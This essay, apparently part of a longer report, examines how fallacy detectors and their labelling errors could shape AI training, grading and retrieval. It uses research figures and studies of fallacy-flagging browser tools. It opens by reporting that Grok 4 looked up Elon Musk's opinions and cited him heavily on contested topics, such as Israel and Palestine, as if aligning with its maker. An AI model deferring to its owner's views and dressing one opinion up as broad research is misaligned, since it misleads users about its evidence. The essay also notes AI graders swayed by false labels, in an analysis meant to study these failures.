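In July 2025, soon after Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4, users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the news site TechCrunch then reproduced the behaviour on several other controversial topics. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes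 a line from the model's visible reasoning: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

According to The Decoder (2025), Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow Musk, and xAI said that doing so was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". In a fuller explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI said that when asked questions such as "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. xAI changed the model's prompts and published the details.

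If xAI's explanation is right, the model mistook a question about Israel and Palestine for one about the company's position. Musk would be an excellent source on the company's position, but owning an AI company gives him no relevant expertise on Israel and Palestine, so citing him fails Walton's field question. Walton and Koszowy describe a similar confusion between expertise and the power to give orders.

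The 54 citations also gave the appearance of extensive research, though they reported one man's opinion. They don't show how far that opinion changed the answers, since Grok might have reached some of the same conclusions without it. Measuring the effect would require asking the same questions with searches for Musk's posts blocked. Users could at least see the searches. If the model had learned Musk's views in training and followed them without searching, users would have had no citations showing his influence.

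## What labelling errors do when a detector guides an AI system

An invented professor or a few copied posts can lead a language model to give up a right answer. A fallacy detector could flag such messages so that the model filters them out. The model would then also filter out any real climatologist flagged by mistake, and it would still be misled by the fakes that the detector missed. How much damage these errors do depends on where the label enters the system.

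### From the label to the answer

Developers could use a detector's labels to choose the text a model learns from, score its answers during training, weight the documents it retrieves, or warn people as they read.

| Use of the label | The detector flags a sound appeal to Anna Keller | The detector misses "everyone has already switched" |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training text | The model sees fewer cases of people rightly relying on an expert | The model sees more text in which a headcount settles the question |
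| Scoring answers in training | The model learns to leave Keller out | The model learns that such sentences earn a good score |
| Weighting retrieved documents | One answer loses a good source | One answer repeats the claim as if it were evidence |
| Warning readers | A reader distrusts Keller | A reader may take the lack of a warning as approval |

Errors in the first two rows are harder to undo, because training changes the model itself. By contrast, someone who finds a fault in a retrieval filter can fix it before the next question.

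No one seems to have filtered training text by fallacy label yet. If someone tried it with a detector like ModernBERT, which rarely flagged text that made no argument, the filter would probably remove claims with sources more often than claims without them. It might well keep the sentence "The heatwaves will get worse" but delete the same sentence when it is attributed to a climatologist.

Fallacy labels have already been used in training, however. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, trained two small models, Llama-2 and Mistral, to write short arguments. They took 1,968 arguments that they assumed to be sound and had ChatGPT write four fallacious counterparts to each, on the same topic and for the same side. Training taught the models to prefer the sound version. The researchers' own method, FIPO, also makes the model name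 each fallacy:

total loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

λ sets the weight of the naming task, and training penalises mistakes on common fallacies more heavily than mistakes on rare ones. One of the methods compared with FIPO used a separate model, trained on the same pairs, to score each new answer. This method comes closest to using a detector to guide training.

GPT-4, which judged the results, found fallacies in 34.5 per cent of Llama-2's arguments after ordinary fine-tuning and in 17 per cent after FIPO. Faulty generalisations fell from 27.5 to 7 per cent, while appeals to emotion and false dilemmas became slightly more common. GPT-4 never reported a "fallacy of credibility", the LOGIC dataset's name for an appeal to authority, before or after training, so the experiment does not show what happened to the models' use of experts. There is some reason for concern, because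 ChatGPT worked from LOGIC's examples, and LOGIC's label covers appeals to any authority, good or bad. A model could learn from the training pairs that citing anyone is a fault, and its fallacy rate would not reveal the problem.

Labels can also affect models that grade other models' answers. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) describes a detector that checks a grader's verdict for four biases, including bandwagon bias. If it finds one, it writes an explanation and asks the grader to reconsider. This detector looks for bias in verdicts rather than fallacies in arguments, but its errors would spread in much the same way. A separate detector may not be necessary. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), warning graders about a bias or having them criticise their own verdicts worked at least as well, including on a new test of authority bias.

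A wrong label can outweigh evidence a grader has gathered itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI grader confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database, as required. A false note from an earlier screening still led the grader to fail the work, with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99. A model that had found Keller's forecast and then read the label "appeal to authority" would be in a similar position.

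Graders can't reliably catch what a detector misses, either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including authority and bandwagon bias, and found that even strong graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares several methods of deciding which retrieved documents a model should rely on. They use relevance, contradictions between documents, similarity or the model's own knowledge, and none uses fallacy labels. One method looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other. This favours whichever claim appears on the most pages, unless something else corrects for copying. A bandwagon label wouldn't solve this, because each copy can state the claim without mentioning how many people believe it.

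### A thousand comments that cite experts

If 1,000 comments each cite an expert, and 700 are sound and 300 unsound, a detector that catches 80 per cent of the unsound ones flags 240 of them and misses 60. The table shows how many sound comments it would also flag, at two false-alarm rates that Singh and colleagues measured for ModernBERT.

| | False positive rate of 16.6% | False positive rate of 58.9% |
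|---|---|---|
| Unsound comments flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Sound comments flagged | 116 | 412 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 37% |
| Share of unflagged comments that are sound | 91% | 83% |

The first rate is for CoCoLoFa's ordinary comments and the second is for constructed arguments covering eight kinds of fallacy, so neither comes from comments like these. Singh and colleagues warn against reading the second as the rate a detector would have in use. The second rate only illustrates how much the false positive rate matters.

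At the higher rate, a flag carries very little information, since 37 per cent of flagged comments are unsound, compared with 30 per cent of all comments. A filter that removed the flagged comments would appear to work, because the share of sound comments would rise from 70 per cent to 83 per cent. But it would also remove 59 per cent of the sound appeals to experts.

The figures also depend on how common bad appeals are. If 900 of the 1,000 comments were sound, only 35 per cent of flags would be correct at the lower rate and 13 per cent at the higher one. A larger share of the same software's flags would therefore be wrong on a forum for climatologists than on a forum where bad appeals are common.

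A system could use such figures to decide how much a flag should change its probability estimate. Suppose a sound comment about Keller's forecast should raise the system's probability of worse heatwaves from 0.3 to 0.66, and an unsound one should leave it at 0.3. Before the system sees the label, its probability should be 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.55. A flag should lower this to 0.42 if the detector has the lower false positive rate, but only to 0.53 if it has the higher one. A system that discards every flagged comment goes back to 0.3 in both cases, which is too low.

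### Two failures and one threshold

False alarms make a system discount sound testimony, and misses make it accept pressure as evidence. Many detectors give each comment a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more bad arguments through, because the scores of sound and unsound comments overlap. For example, if an operator raised the threshold until the detector flagged only 5 per cent of the 700 sound comments, it might catch only half of the 300 unsound ones. False alarms would then fall from 116 to 35, while misses would rise from 60 to 150.

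The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If a miss does *c* times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should flag a comment when the probability that it is unsound exceeds 1 / (1 + *c*). This threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally harmful and 0.25 if a miss is three times as harmful. Separate thresholds for authority and popularity would let the operator treat appeals to experts more leniently than appeals to popularity, but reports of expert consensus can get either label. To reduce both errors at once, the operator needs a better detector, like the one Navyansh Singh trained on matched pairs of arguments.

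The closest experiment on this trade-off used right and wrong answers instead of fallacy labels. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models argue about trivia questions, using logic, emotion or claims of credibility to persuade each other. The researchers then trained models on these conversations to resist wrong answers, accept right ones, or do both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The last column comes from a separate test.

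| Training | Right answer when urged to give a wrong one | Right answer after a correction | Misinformation adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion made it much harder to misinform but almost impossible to correct. It also didn't help the model keep its right answers in the first test, perhaps because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions. Training the model both to resist misinformation and to accept correction improved all three results.

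The models trained on both did not necessarily learn to judge sources. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96 per cent of a smaller, similarly trained model's decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. This works for trivia, where a model may recognise the right answer when it is given. It would help much less with Keller's forecast if the model had no estimate of its own and had to decide whether to trust her.

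No published experiment appears to have trained or steered a model with fallacy labels and then measured its treatment of expert consensus or its calibration, meaning whether claims it rates as 70 per cent likely are true about 70 per cent of the time. Mouchel and colleagues measured only how many fallacies their models produced and how good the arguments were. It is therefore an inference that labelling errors would make a model underrate experts or overrate crowds. This seems likely if the labels strongly influence training, but a large model also learns from much other text that climatologists know about heatwaves, and a few thousand bad labels might change little. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with labels from detectors with different error rates, then ask each copy about matters on which experts and the public disagree.

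### Rejecting the conclusion along with the argument

Even a correct label can mislead a system that treats the conclusion of every flagged argument as false. This mistake is called the argument from fallacy, or the fallacy fallacy. A talk-show host's word is a poor reason to expect worse heatwaves, but heatwaves may still get worse. In Pollock's terms, the label is at most an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the argument supports its conclusion. The system treats it as a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the conclusion is false.

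In the numerical example, a system that ignores the talk-show host keeps its probability at 0.3. If it instead rejects the host's conclusion, it might drop to 0.1, although it has no new information about the weather. The error is worse if the flagged comment was a sound appeal to Keller, because the system has lowered the probability when it should have raised it to 0.66.

A flag can be weak evidence against a conclusion if people use bad arguments more often when they defend false claims than when they defend true ones. This may be true on some subjects, but somebody would have to measure it. A model could also learn to count flags against conclusions from training data in which most fallacies support false claims. The pairs that Mouchel and colleagues used avoid this problem because the sound and fallacious arguments in each pair support the same side.

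### What readers do with flags

People can make the same mistake. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) tested a browser extension that highlights fallacies in online discussions, suggests web searches and asks questions about the highlighted text. Three of the 18 participants said they had treated flagged content as false, though most said they hadn't.

The extension uses a small Llama model to find five fallacies. On examples from LOGIC, the model misclassified 23.0 per cent of appeals to authority and 27.1 per cent of appeals to popularity. For the non-fallacious class, Lim and colleagues used 99 scientific facts, and their counts imply that the model flagged only about four. But plain facts contain no appeal to authority, so this result doesn't show how the model would treat a sound appeal to Keller. The extension's definition of an appeal to popularity also covers the majority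 "of a particular group", which could include climatologists.

Each participant spent 15 minutes on each of two Reddit threads, one with the extension and one without. They picked two dubious passages and wrote a note on each for future readers. With the extension, they started an average of 4.1 searches instead of 2.9 and looked at more results. The suggested searches may explain this better than the flags do. The notes followed the same pattern in both conditions, and participants were about equally satisfied with them. The study didn't measure whether participants' judgement became more accurate.

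Ten participants had mixed feelings about the highlights and four disliked them. Some noticed errors, including unsupported statements the extension had not marked. One worried that people would assume everything outside the highlights was accurate, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Few opened the explanations during the task, and participants generally took a highlight as a sign of some problem, not of a specific fallacy. Readers would therefore probably take a false "appeal to authority" label as a general warning about the sentence.

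The extension told users that it was 84 per cent accurate. Thirteen users were sceptical to some degree, and one said the figure increased their trust. The figure was not much use for judging a highlight, because 84 per cent of the test items were fallacies and nobody knows the share on Reddit.

*Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar extension for news articles. It covers nine fallacies but not appeals to authority or popularity, so it is relevant here only for how people respond to flags. Fifty people who tried a demonstration rated its fallacy detection 4.1 out of 5 on average, but there was no comparison group. One of five experts who tried it, a specialist in Chinese propaganda, admitted knowing little about the Iowa caucuses or climate change, the subjects of two test articles. The same expert warned that corrections can provoke a backlash, but Fan and colleagues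 cite newer research in which corrections generally made people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

Fan and colleagues also ran the detector on 3,825 articles that trained analysts had rated for reliability. Articles with more flags per 1,000 words tended to be less reliable (a correlation of −0.30). A good detector would produce this result, but a detector that reacted to angry or one-sided writing might too. They accept that they haven't shown that the flagged fallacies are real.

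One of the paper's examples looks like a false alarm. An article in *The Economist* mentions low attendance at Iowa's caucuses, adds that extreme cold can make it worse, and notes that forecasters expect a blizzard. The extension calls this a hasty generalization, but the article only names a likely cause of low attendance. For each flag, the extension also offers up to three levels of correction and a chat with a language model. It words its flags cautiously ("This may be an example of..."), but a reader who doubts a flag still sees several paragraphs supporting it.

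Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* that flags don't teach people to recognise fallacies for themselves. They built a chatbot tutor that asks students for evidence and challenges their assumptions, and 20 participants rated it above ordinary language models. The tutor used texts from a dataset of fallacies in US presidential debates. One criterion for a good tutor was that it should not change its position when a student argues back. This is sensible if the fallacy label is correct, but if the label is wrong, the tutor is designed to hold its position even against a student who is defending a sound appeal to a climatologist.
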